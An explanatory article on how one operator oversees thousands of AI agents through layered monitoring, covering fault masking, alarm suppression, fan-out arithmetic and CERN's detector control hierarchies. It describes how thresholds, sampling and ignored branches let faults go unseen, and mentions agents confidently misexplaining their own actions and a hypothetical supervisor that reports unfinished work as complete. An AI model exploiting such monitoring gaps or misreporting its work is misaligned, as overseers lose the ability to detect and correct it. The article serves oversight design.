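# How one operator oversees a large AI deployment, and how layered monitoring can hide faults

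## What does one operator's oversight of a large AI deployment consist of?

An AI deployment is a set of AI systems at work on real tasks. The *operator* is the person responsible for watching those systems while they run, with the authority to step in when something goes wrong. A large deployment may run thousands of *agents* at once. An agent is an AI model that completes a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as searching files, writing code, filling in forms and sending messages. Nobody can read everything these agents do, so the operator relies on a *monitoring hierarchy*, a tree in which each level summarizes the reports from the level below and passes the summary up. The operator sits at the top and mostly sees summaries of summaries, along with a short list of alarms.

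Control rooms in power stations and on oil platforms have worked like this for decades, and so have the teams that run particle detectors and large computer networks. A known weakness of this arrangement is that it can hide faults. For example, if a pump stops and its backup starts, the tile for the cooling system can stay green, and the operator may never learn that only one of the plant's two pumps still works.

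### From a tool call to the dashboard

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. The agents verify identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks.

The lowest level of such a deployment consists of tools, which are ordinary programs that an agent can call, such as a credit bureau lookup. A tool returns a result or an error message, and the monitoring software records how long the call took.

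Agents are one level up. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, "A process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." Most automated software follows steps that a developer wrote beforehand, even when it runs unattended. An agent works out its steps during the run from its goal, its memory and what it observes, so a monitor has no complete list of correct steps to compare the record with. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that constraints such as sandboxes (sealed environments that limit what an agent can touch) on their own guard only against failures that someone predicted, and that monitoring is meant to catch the others.

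*A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of records that engineers can keep about an agent. AgentOps is the practice of running and maintaining agent systems.

- Metrics are running numbers: seconds per tool call, steps per task, the share of tasks that succeed, the number of tokens used (a token is a fragment of text).
- Logs are time-stamped lines about what an agent did.
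- Traces show which agent called which other agent or tool, with the inputs and outputs of each step. Wang and colleagues rate them the most important record, because a language model often generates those inputs and outputs and nobody can be sure of them in advance.
- Model data are the internals of the language model, such as the scores it gave to candidate tokens. The bank can collect these if it runs an open model on its own machines. If it treats the model as a black box, it has only what went in and what came out.
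- Checkpoints save the agent's memory and surroundings at a given step, so that engineers can go back to that step after a failure.

The messages, reasoning, actions and results of one run together make up its *trajectory*.

Very little of this reaches the levels above. In the bank, one agent might take a client's application, split it into subtasks and delegate each to another agent. Those agents return an answer (identity confirmed, credit record clean) but seldom the trajectory behind it, so the agents condense the information before any monitoring tool does. Wang and colleagues cite research that found agents adding other agents' messages to their working context without checking whether the messages were consistent or trustworthy. The agent that delegated a subtask can therefore treat a mistake in the answer as fact.

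Automated monitors read the trajectories. An online monitor checks an action before the agent carries it out and can block it. An offline monitor reads the record afterwards and can look for patterns that build up slowly. The timing of these checks matters. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Each monitor passes up a verdict, a score or a flag. Engineers monitoring ordinary software can generally take the incoming data as accurate, but much of the data about an agent comes from a language model and may be wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore want anomaly detection to test the data before using them to judge the system.

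At the top, the dashboard shows a *status summary* for each branch of the tree, which condenses everything beneath it into one report. Each separately monitored part, whether an agent, a tool, a service or a monitor, is called a *component*. An *aggregation rule* produces the summary from the states of the components below, for instance by taking the worst state, the majority state or an average. The bank's operator might see client onboarding marked as normal, with 98.7 percent of applications complete, beside a list of alarms. From there the operator can open the details, pause agents, return a run to a checkpoint, or *escalate* (pass the warning to someone with wider responsibility or the authority to stop the activity). Foster describes the job as shifting from giving commands to allocating attention.

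Some problems have no obvious place in this tree. Agents can each follow their own rules and still interact in ways that produce a bad result for the whole system. Each component would look normal on its own, and Wang and colleagues knew of no effective method in the industry for detecting such cases.

### How large the numbers are

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and uses them heavily in its own research, made the oversight of agents one of three things it reports on publicly in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists coverage, latency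 and escalation rate as the quantities Anthropic uses to describe its oversight. Anthropic says coverage is complete because every action goes through an online monitor before the agent carries it out, as CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports, and that the check usually takes seconds.

The volumes below are those that Mint reports. The last column is arithmetic from them and assumes an even flow.

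| Stage | Volume | Average pace |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decisions analysed | over 1 billion in August | about 370 a second |
| Decisions blocked by the online monitor | 1 in 47,000, or about 21,000 in August | one every two minutes |
| Transcripts flagged by the offline monitor for more automated review | about 100,000 a week | ten a minute |
| Cases passed to people | about 50 a week | one every three to four hours |

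Automated review thus resolves 1,999 of every 2,000 flagged transcripts. Infobae reports that the offline monitor flags one to two records per thousand. If those records are the same as Mint's transcripts, the monitor reads 50 to 100 million a week, and at most one in a million reaches a person through this channel.

These numbers are self-reported by one company for one platform, though Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to check such metrics. They measure the monitors' activity, including how much they covered, how fast they worked, and how much they escalated. A harmful action that both monitors missed would be counted only in the first row, as one more decision analysed.

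### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of how to build systems that people can justifiably rely on, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Algirdas Avižienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr, sets out the definitions. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or presumed cause of an error.

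Suppose an engineer at the bank changes a setting, and the credit-history tool starts returning last year's stored records without marking them as old. The wrong setting is the fault, which engineers would call dormant until an agent requests a record. When an agent does, it holds last year's clean record in its memory as the client's current one, which is the error. The bank's service has not failed yet, and it may never fail if the client has taken on no new debts. The failure occurs when the bank grants a loan to someone who defaulted in the spring.

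Whether an event is called a failure or a fault depends on the level. When the tool hands out an old record, the team that maintains it counts this as a failure, because the tool is meant to provide current records. For the agent that receives the record, the same event is an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues describe this as a chain, in which the failure of one component becomes a fault for the next. In a monitoring hierarchy, the chain can extend up several levels while reports about it go no further than the first.

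### Two ways for a fault to stay out of sight

*Fault masking* means that a fault exists at a lower level but is not visible at a higher one. In *masking by recovery*, a backup, retry or vote corrects the fault's effect. In *masking by reporting*, a summary, threshold or filter leaves the fault out.

An illustrative four-line log from Wang and colleagues shows how ordinary masking by recovery is. An agent calls a weather tool for Singapore. A second later the call times out and the log records an error. Within the same second the agent falls back on cached weather data, which lets it continue its task, and the last line records in the agent's memory that the tool did not succeed. The fallback is good engineering, since a deployment that stopped at every timeout would be of little use, and much of reliability engineering involves building similar fallbacks.

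All four lines stay in the log, however, and the level above may count the task as complete. If the weather service has been down for a week, every task since then can count as complete while using older and older forecasts. Masking by recovery becomes an oversight problem when no one learns of the recovery. The deployment then depends on its backup, though no one decided that it should. When the backup fails too, the operator sees what looks like a sudden failure, although the original fault began a week earlier.

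A definition of an anomaly can easily leave such cases out. Wang and colleagues discuss one from an earlier study, *Who&When*, in which a step is anomalous if the task failed but would have succeeded had that one step been normal. If the agent with the cached weather data completes its task, then by this definition its run contains no anomalous step, even if there was a timeout.

Wang and colleagues find the definition too narrow, partly because a run can finish normally and still give a wrong answer. They widen it to anything before, during or after execution that interrupts a task or keeps it from completing effectively, but this still leaves out a fault from which the system recovers well.

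Reporting can mask a fault even when no backup has corrected it. Suppose a monitor at the bank detects that 4 in every 1,000 credit records are out of date, but the engineers have set the dashboard to change colour at 10 in 1,000. The dashboard tile stays green even though the monitor one level down has recorded the fault, and some clients get the wrong decision.

### Alarms, and three ways to remove them

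An *alarm* is a signal that something is abnormal and needs a response from a person. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's guideline *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), known as YA-711, the primary function of an alarm system is to warn the operator about an abnormal situation, and every alarm should require a response. Messages that require no response belong in a log. The directorate commissioned the guideline from a research institute in Halden after its supervision of offshore installations had revealed unsatisfactory alarm systems.

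The guideline separates three ways of keeping an alarm off the operator's main list.

- *Alarm filtering* removes the alarm so that the operator can find it nowhere in the system. The guideline's diagram marks it "not recommended".
- *Alarm suppression* keeps the alarm off the main display while it remains available at a more detailed level. During an emergency shutdown, for example, operators expect a stream of alarms about stopped pumps and low pressures. Rules should suppress these, so that a valve that has failed to close stands out.
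- *Alarm shelving* is an operator's own temporary removal of an alarm to a separate list, where it stays until someone takes it off again. The directorate regards shelving as a last resort for nuisance alarms that the automatic rules did not catch.

Suppression differs from filtering in that it leaves a record investigators can consult later. The alarm system's secondary function is to serve as a log for analysing incidents, and the directorate wants suppressed alarms included in that log. If an alarm is filtered instead, the alarm system has no entry to alert an investigator to it.

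These terms vary in meaning. The directorate acknowledges that it redefined some terms already in use in its industry. Even within YA-711, signal filtering differs from alarm filtering. It is a normal step that removes noise, such as small rapid oscillations, from a sensor's readings before any alarm exists. Network security uses other terms. Srikumar and Nguyen recount that engineers there had too much traffic to log, so they turned to sampling and kept, for example, one packet of data in every 1,000. By the Norwegian test, that comes close to filtering, since nobody can find the other 999 packets in the log afterwards. The name of a function in an unfamiliar tool is a poor guide to what it does, so it is more useful to find out where a removed alarm goes.

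### Too much or too little

YA-711 also sets out how many alarms an operator can handle in steady operation. One every five minutes is manageable, one every two minutes is likely to be over-demanding, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. If each blocked action in Anthropic's figures set off an alarm for a single operator, the alarms would arrive at the over-demanding rate, day and night. The flagged transcripts would arrive at about ten times the one-a-minute threshold. Only the 50 cases a week would be a manageable number, and each can take much longer to judge than a pressure alarm. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a reviewer at the bank has to decide whether an agent made a defensible judgment or a discriminatory one, which takes knowledge of the field as well as skill at sorting alerts.

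The operator therefore has to leave out some of the record. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every reasoning step and tool call becomes impractically expensive, and that security analysts who receive thousands of alerts a day routinely miss critical signals. They recommend monitoring in proportion to risk, with closer attention to an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications than to one that summarises meetings. This is sensible, but somebody has to assign the risk levels before a fault appears, so a fault in an agent rated low-risk gets the least monitoring. An operator could not read all 100,000 transcripts flagged each week, but one who receives only 50 depends on the rule that set aside the other 99,950, even when that rule is faulty.

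## How many AI agents can one person supervise?

How many agents one person can supervise depends on what counts as supervision. Someone who checks each agent in turn can manage a handful, while someone who responds only to alerts may nominally supervise tens of thousands. The larger number depends more on the alert settings than on the person. Researchers who study how people control robots worked out an estimate for the first case in the early 2000s, and the same arithmetic applies to the second.

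### The fan-out estimate

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long it can work unattended before it needs attention. *Interaction time* is how long a person must then spend on the robot before it can be left alone again. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that the number of robots one person can operate at once, called *fan-out*, rises when robots can work unattended for longer and need less interaction.

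The formula takes only a few steps. Write NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time. Each robot goes through a cycle of length NT + IT and occupies the person for IT of it, so it demands a share IT / (NT + IT) of the person's attention. The person has only one whole attention to divide, so the number of robots is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The "plus one" is the robot the person is dealing with while the others run. For AI agents that can work for 12 minutes and then need 2 minutes of attention, the formula gives 12 / 2 + 1 = 7. The person spends 2 minutes on each of the seven agents and gets back to the first after 14 minutes, just as it needs attention again.

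This schedule leaves no time for anything else. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the estimate. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) lists three sources of it: problems queue while the person handles another, the person needs time to understand the situation again after switching, and the corrective action takes time. Including these waits lowered the estimated number of unmanned vehicles one operator could manage by 36 to 67 percent.

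Suppose the person in the example needs one more minute per visit to reread the task and find out what the agent has done since the last visit. Each visit now takes three minutes, and the estimate falls from seven agents to 12 / 3 + 1 = 5, a drop of 29 percent. Cummings and Mitchell found larger losses, which would leave the person with two to four agents.

Even the corrected fan-out figure depends on simplifying assumptions. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues used neglect tolerance to predict how teams of robots would perform, but only "under certain independence assumptions" (*Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*). Mohan, Wijesoma and colleagues extended the model to account for false alarms, which take up an operator's attention when the robot doesn't need it (*Validating extended neglect tolerance model for human robot interactions*, 2011). Whetten,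 Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing a set of robots, and their results suggested that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. Fan-out is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as a staffing target.

### Experiments with several robots

*Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, by Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, compared predictions of this kind with the results when one user guided three robots on a mission to explore and find goals. Bahodi and colleagues, following the original fan-out model, took three as a reasonable number for one operator. They then tested what happens with six, and whether explicit warnings help.

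The study's 22 participants, mostly students, watched simulated robots follow planned paths across a map. Every five seconds, a randomly chosen robot began to veer off at 15 degrees. Unless the participant redirected it within six seconds, it either found its own way back or stopped. Each participant completed four sessions of two and a half minutes, supervising three robots and six robots, each with and without a warning icon beside the name of any straying robot. The analysis covers 21 participants because one preferred to watch and never intervened.

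The median participant supervising six robots let two robots stop when there were no warnings and none when there were. Warnings also shortened the average reaction to a straying robot by about two seconds with six robots and about one second with three, which is a lot when a robot may stop after six seconds. How manageable a job feels is apparently a poor guide to performance, since two thirds of the participants said that none of the conditions felt unmanageable, although they had done measurably worse with six robots and no warnings.

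The warnings led more than half of the participants to stop using the map to watch the robots and use it only to steer them back on course. Bahodi and colleagues report that participants lost their overview of the other robots. One participant would deal with a warning, return to the list and find that another robot had gone off course meanwhile.

Participants also rated the robots as more capable when there were six, although the software was the same. The experimenters had kept the total number of faults constant, so each of the six robots failed less often, and some robots corrected themselves only because the participant was too slow to step in. One participant said that seeing robots correct themselves increased their trust. Unlike masked recoveries, these were visible on the map.

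The constant number of faults also limits what we can learn about fan-out from the experiment. Going from three robots to six gave participants more places to look but no more faults to handle. The sessions were short, the participants were novices, and any robot that strayed did so visibly. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that accurate warnings help people respond, and that people who have them tend to stop looking elsewhere.

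### Supervision by exception

In *supervision by exception*, the person leaves the agents alone until an alert arrives. If 30,000 agents, about as many as on Anthropic's platform, produce one alert per 1,000 hours of agent work, they produce 30 alerts an hour. At two minutes each, the alerts fill the person's whole hour. The fan-out formula gives almost the same limit. With a neglect time of 1,000 hours, or 60,000 minutes, one person can supervise 60,000 / 2 + 1 = 30,001 agents.

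Alerts arrive unevenly, so a person whose whole hour is already filled with them can never catch up after a busy spell. If alerts arrive at random and each takes exactly two minutes, then by queueing theory the average wait is one minute when alerts fill half the hour and nine minutes when they fill nine-tenths of it. When they fill all of it, the queue keeps growing. If each alert takes three minutes because the person has to recover the context, and the person should be busy for only half the hour, the number of agents one person can supervise falls from 30,000 to 10,000.

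A much easier way to increase the number is to raise the alert threshold. If that removes half of the alerts, the same person can now "supervise" 60,000 agents, although the agents are no better than before. A robot's neglect time is supposed to end when its performance drops. In supervision by exception, an alert stands in for that drop, so an agent that goes wrong without triggering one appears to need no attention. A high number of agents per person can therefore mean either that the agents are reliable or that the monitors are insensitive.

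### The value of an alert

If the person has time for only so many alerts, it matters which ones they get. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, built software assistants to choose the alerts for Army small-unit operations, with hundreds of people, robots and vehicles spread over an area, and for a handful of cooperating robots.

The *value of information* is how useful a piece of news is for making a decision. The *value of an alert* also depends on the drawbacks and benefits of interrupting the person. The two are usually both high or both low, but a valuable report may not be worth an alert if the person is busy with something far more urgent. Old news may be worth an alert if the person seems to have forgotten it and will soon make a decision that depends on it.

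The assistants sort each potential alert into one of a few priority levels, four for the Army and three for the robots, using rules developed with feedback from experts in the field. The rules take into account the plan, the age and source of the information, how busy the person appears to be and what the person already knows. During fast-paced operations, the assistant can hide all but the top-level alerts. The assistants do not compute an exact value for each alert. Wilkins and colleagues argue that nobody can list every possible outcome in such settings and assign it a value, and that precise results from an inaccurate model create a false sense of security.

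These rules are useful against slow faults because the value of an alert depends on how far the new information departs from what the *person* last saw, even if it differs only slightly from what the software last received. Suppose the share of outdated credit records at the bank grows by 1 in 1,000 every week. Each weekly change will look trivial, but if the operator last looked eight weeks ago, the share has grown by 8 in 1,000 since then, which may well deserve an alert.

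Experts judged fewer than 10 percent of the assistants' alerts to be unwanted. That compares well with medicine. Wilkins and colleagues cite a study in which 86 percent of alarms in a paediatric intensive care unit were false. But the 10 percent figure covers only alerts the assistants issued, so it doesn't reflect any important alerts they wrongly held back.

The method is also harder to apply to today's AI agents. The assistants looked for departures from a shared plan that specified expected outcomes, such as a team member reaching a certain place by a certain time. Today's agents seldom follow a plan that complete. The software also has to guess how busy the person is and what they remember.

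### Ray's model of a supervising agent

A designer can also put another AI agent in charge of the worker agents. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) treats this as an economics problem about how many agents the designer should use and how strongly their rewards should depend on results.

In the basic model there are n identical workers. Each chooses an effort e at a cost of ½ce², so extra effort becomes more and more expensive. The designer cannot observe effort, only a noisy measure of the team's total output:

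y = e₁ + … + eₙ + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance G(n)σ²

Here σ² is the uncertainty in the measurement, and G(n) grows faster than the team does, because Ray assumes that large teams are disproportionately hard to measure. Each worker receives a fixed payment plus a share b of y. Workers dislike variable pay to a degree r, which may sound odd for software, but Ray points out that very low pay could use up an agent's budget and make it power down. If each unit of output sells for q, the best share for a team of a given size is

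b = q / (1 + r·c·G(n)·σ²)

When measurement is noisier, rewards should be weaker, because pay would otherwise depend too much on luck. A designer who can also choose the team's size should make much of the adjustment by shrinking the team, since a smaller team is easier to measure. When G is a power function, G(n) = Anᵞ with γ above 1, the smaller team exactly offsets the extra noise, so the best rewards stay the same. With γ = 2, quadrupling σ² halves the best team size and leaves b at q/2. Ray's abstract presents constant rewards as a general result, but the proof holds only for power functions. For other functions, rewards still change, but by less than they would with a fixed team.

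Ray then adds a supervising agent, which puts effort m into monitoring at a cost of k per unit and so divides the variance by m. A cheaper supervisor makes a larger team worthwhile, and the best supervisors should be paired with the best workers. Surprisingly, worse measurement leads to less monitoring. With γ = 2 again, quadrupling σ² now cuts both the team and the monitoring effort to a quarter, because the designer runs fewer agents, which need less supervision. A rise in r, which Ray interprets as a stronger preference for safety, also reduces both.

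The advice to use fewer agents when their work is hard to observe is sensible, but it depends heavily on the assumption about G. The model does not estimate how many agents a human operator can supervise. Its supervisor is an AI agent that never tires and can buy as much monitoring as it is willing to pay for. Ray acknowledges that the model also leaves out differences between agents, motives other than pay, and ethical and safety constraints. The simulations plot the model's equations and do not test them on real agents.

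The most important omission for fault masking is systematic error. The error term averages zero, so measured output can be too high or too low by chance, but not too high every time. A supervisor that always reported unfinished work as complete would produce precise but wrong measurements, and more monitoring of the same kind would not correct them.

### How developers oversee their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. Most used agents daily (12 of the 17). Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, because developers elsewhere were often reluctant to discuss their work.

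Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it, and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. They seldom watched an agent while it was running, and most never sought out its reasoning. A few noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect that live monitoring was rare because the tasks were small and finished quickly.

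Developers spent most of their remaining effort reviewing the results, and interaction time here varied widely. To change something like a font size, one developer spent quite a while trying to understand code they had not written. When an agent fixed one problem, it might also have altered other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review everything again. Some found it useless to redirect an agent that had gone wrong, so they stopped it and started over.

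Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts in these reviews.

- Developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work, and checked the plan instead of the code.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs, explanations and summaries of changes for anything odd.
- On unfamiliar ground they trusted the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and was reassured when the answers matched.

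Such shortcuts can greatly increase fan-out. If an agent works for 40 minutes and a full review takes 20, one developer can keep up with three agents. If the developer skims the work in five minutes instead, they can keep up with nine. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but leave open which of them are safe. One developer still read and approved every line of serious work, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each habit is, and developers who hand over longer tasks may work differently.

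### Errors that look plausible

An operator can see when a robot veers off its path at 15 degrees and when it returns. But an agent that misreads a credit record delivers a report that looks the same as a correct one. Its explanation may not help, since one of the developers estimated that an agent was wrong about why it had done something 10 percent of the time, and very confident when it was wrong. The operator therefore cannot tell when neglect time has run out, and interaction time has to include looking for an error that may not exist.

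It is also doubtful that agents fail independently, since thousands of them may run on the same model and call the same tools. If a bad update triggers an alert in 1 percent of 30,000 agents, 300 alerts arrive together, which is ten hours of work at two minutes each. If the update instead causes plausible wrong answers, it may trigger no alerts, and the fault spreads through the deployment without adding to the operator's workload.

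The robot figures could also be too low for some work. An operator can often pause an agent for an hour with little harm, unlike a drone in flight, and a good automated test can check some results faster than any person could. Where such tests are reliable, one person may be able to supervise far more than seven agents. But one of the developers said that a person who relies on tests instead of reading the code still has to take full responsibility for the tests.

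## How is the state of thousands of components condensed for one operator?

To supervise by exception, an operator needs thousands of readings condensed into a display one person can follow. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a well-documented case. Its Large Hadron Collider collides particle beams inside four detectors, ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb. *Hierarchies of Alarms for Large Distributed Systems* (Boccioli, Gonzalez Berges and colleagues, 2013) explains that the main goal of CERN's layered control systems is to let one person supervise a complete installation from a central user interface. One installation can have several million parameters and up to 250,000 defined alarms.

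These control systems manage equipment such as power supplies, cooling and gas, while other software handles the physics data. Barriuso Poy, Boterenbrood and colleagues (2008), in *The detector control system of the ATLAS experiment*, note that ATLAS is in a cavern 100 metres underground, which nobody can enter during operation because of the radiation. The operator therefore depends on the control system for nearly all information about the equipment.

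### Commands go down and states come up

All four experiments model their equipment as a tree of *finite state machines*. Each machine is always in one of a limited number of states and moves between them according to fixed rules. For example, an ATLAS power supply can be OFF, RAMPING_UP, ON or TRIPPED, where TRIPPED means a protective cut-out has switched it off.

Gaspar (2001), in *JCOP Framework Hierarchical Controls*, describes the two kinds of node in the software that the experiments share. *Device units* at the bottom of the tree translate a device's readings into a state. *Control units* above them make decisions based on their children's states. When the operator tells the top node to get ready, each control unit sends commands to its children, down to the device units, which act on the hardware. States pass back up the tree. Masetti (2011), in *Implementation of a Large Scale Control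 System for a High-Energy Physics Detector*, points out that a command changes a device's state only once the hardware has responded, so an ON at the top shows more than that the operator sent the command.

A control unit works out its own state from an ordered list of rules. Hwong, Willemse and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of the Control Hierarchy Modeling*, reproduce part of the list for a wheel-shaped section of CMS, a detector whose tree has more than 30,000 nodes. If the wheel is OFF, the software checks these conditions from the top and applies the first one that holds:

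1. If any child is in ERROR, the wheel goes to ERROR.
2. If any child is RAMPING, it goes to RAMPING.
3. If all children are in STANDBY, it goes to STANDBY.
4. If all children are ON, it goes to ON.
5. If no child is OFF and at least one is in STANDBY, it goes to STANDBY.

If one of the wheel's children is in ERROR, one is RAMPING and ten are ON, the wheel's state becomes ERROR, and the level above receives no information about the other eleven children.

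Missing information needs its own state, because otherwise a branch that has stopped reporting might keep showing its last good value. ATLAS uses UNKNOWN when the software cannot verify a condition, for instance because it has lost contact with a sensor, and a parent with an UNKNOWN child cannot become READY. ALICE has a similar state, NO_CONTROL, for network interruptions.

The rules can also be wrong. Hwong and colleagues analysed more than 40 classes, which are reusable sets of rules, and found problems in six. In a class for part of a cooling system, a parent in ERROR moved to NO_CONNECTION if any child had lost its connection, and a parent in NO_CONNECTION moved to ERROR if any child had an error. If one child had lost its connection and another had an error, the parent would switch between the two states forever. Another class could never return to OFF after leaving it.

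Such mistakes seem trivial but are easy to miss, because a class usually has more than 100 lines of code. Testing every combination is also impossible. *Analysing the Control Software of the Compact Muon Solenoid Experiment* (2011) conservatively estimates that the full CMS system has a number of possible states equal to 1 followed by 30,000 zeros. The researchers instead used software to check each class separately, and it typically located an error in less than a second.

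### Operating state and severity

The operator wants to know what the equipment is doing and whether anything is wrong with it. A single state doesn't show both well. Masetti, who worked on the control system for the part of CMS that tracks charged particles, shows a tree in which ERROR has replaced ON or OFF in the upper nodes. The operator can see that there is a fault somewhere, but has to open the branches to find out whether most of the detector is on or off.

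ATLAS avoids this with two parallel trees. One carries the operating state, such as READY or NOT_READY. The other carries a severity, which ATLAS calls Status:

- OK means that there is no known problem.
- WARNING means that normal operation is possible, but someone should investigate to prevent a later malfunction.
- ERROR means that normal operation is impossible or soon will be.
- FATAL means that normal operation is impossible, other systems may suffer too, and someone must react immediately.

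A branch can therefore be READY with a WARNING, whereas a single state could show only one of the two. The severity can also trigger automatic recovery. Barriuso Poy and colleagues give the example of a detector segment whose power supplies trip during startup. The Status changes to ERROR, and the software can then repeat the start command. If the equipment has overheated and the Status is FATAL, the software switches the whole segment off.

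If the second start succeeds, the segment is READY and OK again, and the display no longer shows that it needed two attempts. This is masking by recovery, but ATLAS writes every state change and every automatic action to a central database.

ALICE went further in keeping minor problems away from the top node. *Finite State Machines for Integration and Control in ALICE* (De Cataldo, Augustinus and colleagues, 2007) describes three severity levels, of which only the upper two reach the node above the 18 sub-detectors. The lowest, WARNING, stays below because it is harmless and doesn't require the operator to intervene. The paper also recommends automatic recovery for warnings, since only small crews would be on shift. Each choice is sensible separately, but together they mean that a device could go into WARNING and recover every night for a month without changing the top node.

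### Counting the devices

Separate severity levels still don't show how many devices are affected. Masetti notes that with the usual rules, the top node looks the same whether 1 percent or 95 percent of the devices are in ERROR. The rules were also too strict for CMS in practice. Data-taking waits until the tracker is ON and stops when it leaves that state, so one failed power channel among thousands could have halted the experiment.

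Masetti solved this by sending counts up the tree. For each branch, the software keeps the total number of devices of each type and the number with each property, such as being on or in error. The tracker has 356 control channels with two yes-or-no properties each, and 3,888 low-voltage and 3,888 high-voltage channels with three each. By these counts there are 24,040 values, though Masetti gives 25,464. The top node reduces them to 11 whole numbers.

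The tracker typically counts as ON when more than 95 percent of its high-voltage channels are on, and as in ERROR when more than 5 percent of its channels are in error. If the second rule were applied to the high-voltage channels alone, 194 of them could be faulty without putting the tracker in ERROR.

The safety rule has no such tolerance. A single high-voltage channel that is on puts the whole tracker into a state called HVMIXED, meaning it is not ready for the accelerator to inject beam. CMS is lenient where a false stop would waste data and strict where a false all-clear could damage the detector.

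The display would still reflect the 194 faulty channels, because it shows percentages beside the state and the operator can follow them down to the devices. Masetti also added a second shade of green for when every device is on, to distinguish it from "nearly all". The shifter guide for another part of CMS, CMS GEM's *Finite State Machine (FSM)*, offers a choice between percentages and ratios. The ratio is easier to read when faults are rare, since one channel in 3,888 is only 0.03 percent.

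### Excluded and ignored branches

Some equipment stays broken for weeks, and its ERROR state would hide any new fault in the same branch. The operator can therefore change how a branch takes part in the tree. Gaspar defines several modes for this, and these four show the main differences.

| Mode | Does it receive commands from its parent? | Does its state count for its parent? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
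| Included | yes | yes | normal operation |
| Excluded | no | no | the branch is faulty, or someone wants to test it separately |
| Ignored | yes | no | the branch reports a wrong state or is only partly faulty, and the operator wants to proceed |
| Commands disabled | no | yes | an expert is repairing something the experiment has to wait for |

LHCb and the other experiments need the "ignored" mode because a broken sensor can make working equipment look faulty. If the operator excluded the equipment, it would no longer switch on and off with the rest. Ignoring it keeps it working and prevents its false ERROR from stopping the run. But the parent also disregards any real ERROR from that branch, so an operator who wrongly blames the sensor can hide a real fault.

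ATLAS calls this practice "error masking". Barriuso Poy and colleagues explain that disabling or excluding the faulty elements effectively removes the error condition from the system, so normal operation can resume. In the terms used here, it is masking by reporting, done on purpose by someone who knows about the fault, though the next person on shift may not.

Exclusion also changes the percentages. On CMS, excluded devices drop out of the total, so if an operator excludes 388 of the 3,888 high-voltage channels and the other 3,500 are on, the software calculates that 100 percent are on. It also keeps a second total that includes the excluded channels, but this helps only if somebody compares the two totals.

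Two safeguards limit the risk. At the start of an ATLAS shift, the operator has to resolve every active alarm, or understand and mask it, and then include all the main sections of the detector that will take part in the run. In CMS, emergency shutdowns work regardless of these modes, so if the temperature becomes dangerous, the software cuts the power even to an excluded section.

### How 23 alarms become one

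Besides the state tree, the operator has a list of alarms. A large failure can set off so many of them that the list becomes hard to interpret. Masetti placed alarms only on causes, not on their effects. If a power converter is off, every circuit board in the crate it supplies reports an error, but only the converter has an alarm. This works when the designer knows in advance what causes what.

The method of Boccioli and colleagues needs only the tree. CERN developed it with ETM, the company behind WinCC OA, the commercial supervisory software that the detectors use. An ordinary *summary alarm* becomes active as soon as one of the alarms beneath it does, which by itself makes the list longer, since the summary appears in addition to its children. A *hierarchical alarm* is a summary alarm with a threshold for hiding them. It works as follows:

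1. A value leaves its permitted range, and its alarm becomes active.
2. The hierarchical alarm above it becomes active too.
3. The software counts how many of the hierarchical alarm's children are both active and visible.
4. If the count reaches the threshold, the software hides the children and shows the parent. If not, it hides the parent and leaves the children on the list.
5. The same count takes place one level up. A parent that the software hid in step 4 does not count there, even though it is active.

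Suppose two parents, B1 and B2, sit under a top alarm A1, and all three have a threshold of two. Two of B1's children are active, so B1 replaces them on the list. Only one of B2's children is active, so that child stays visible and B2 does not appear. A1 has two active children, but only B1 is visible, so A1 stays hidden. The operator sees two lines, B1 and the one active alarm under B2.

The larger example of Boccioli and colleagues comes from the endcaps of a CMS calorimeter, which measures the energy of particles. The detector has an endcap at each end, known as the plus side and the minus side, and each endcap consists of two D-shaped halves called "dees". Each dee has four alarms, for high voltage, low voltage, cooling and temperature. If everything fails at once, there are 23 alarms: 16 from devices, four summarizing the dees, two summarizing the sides and one summarizing both endcaps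 together. With suitable thresholds, each dee's summary replaces its four device alarms, each side's summary replaces those of its two dees, and the top summary replaces those of the two sides, leaving one alarm on the list.

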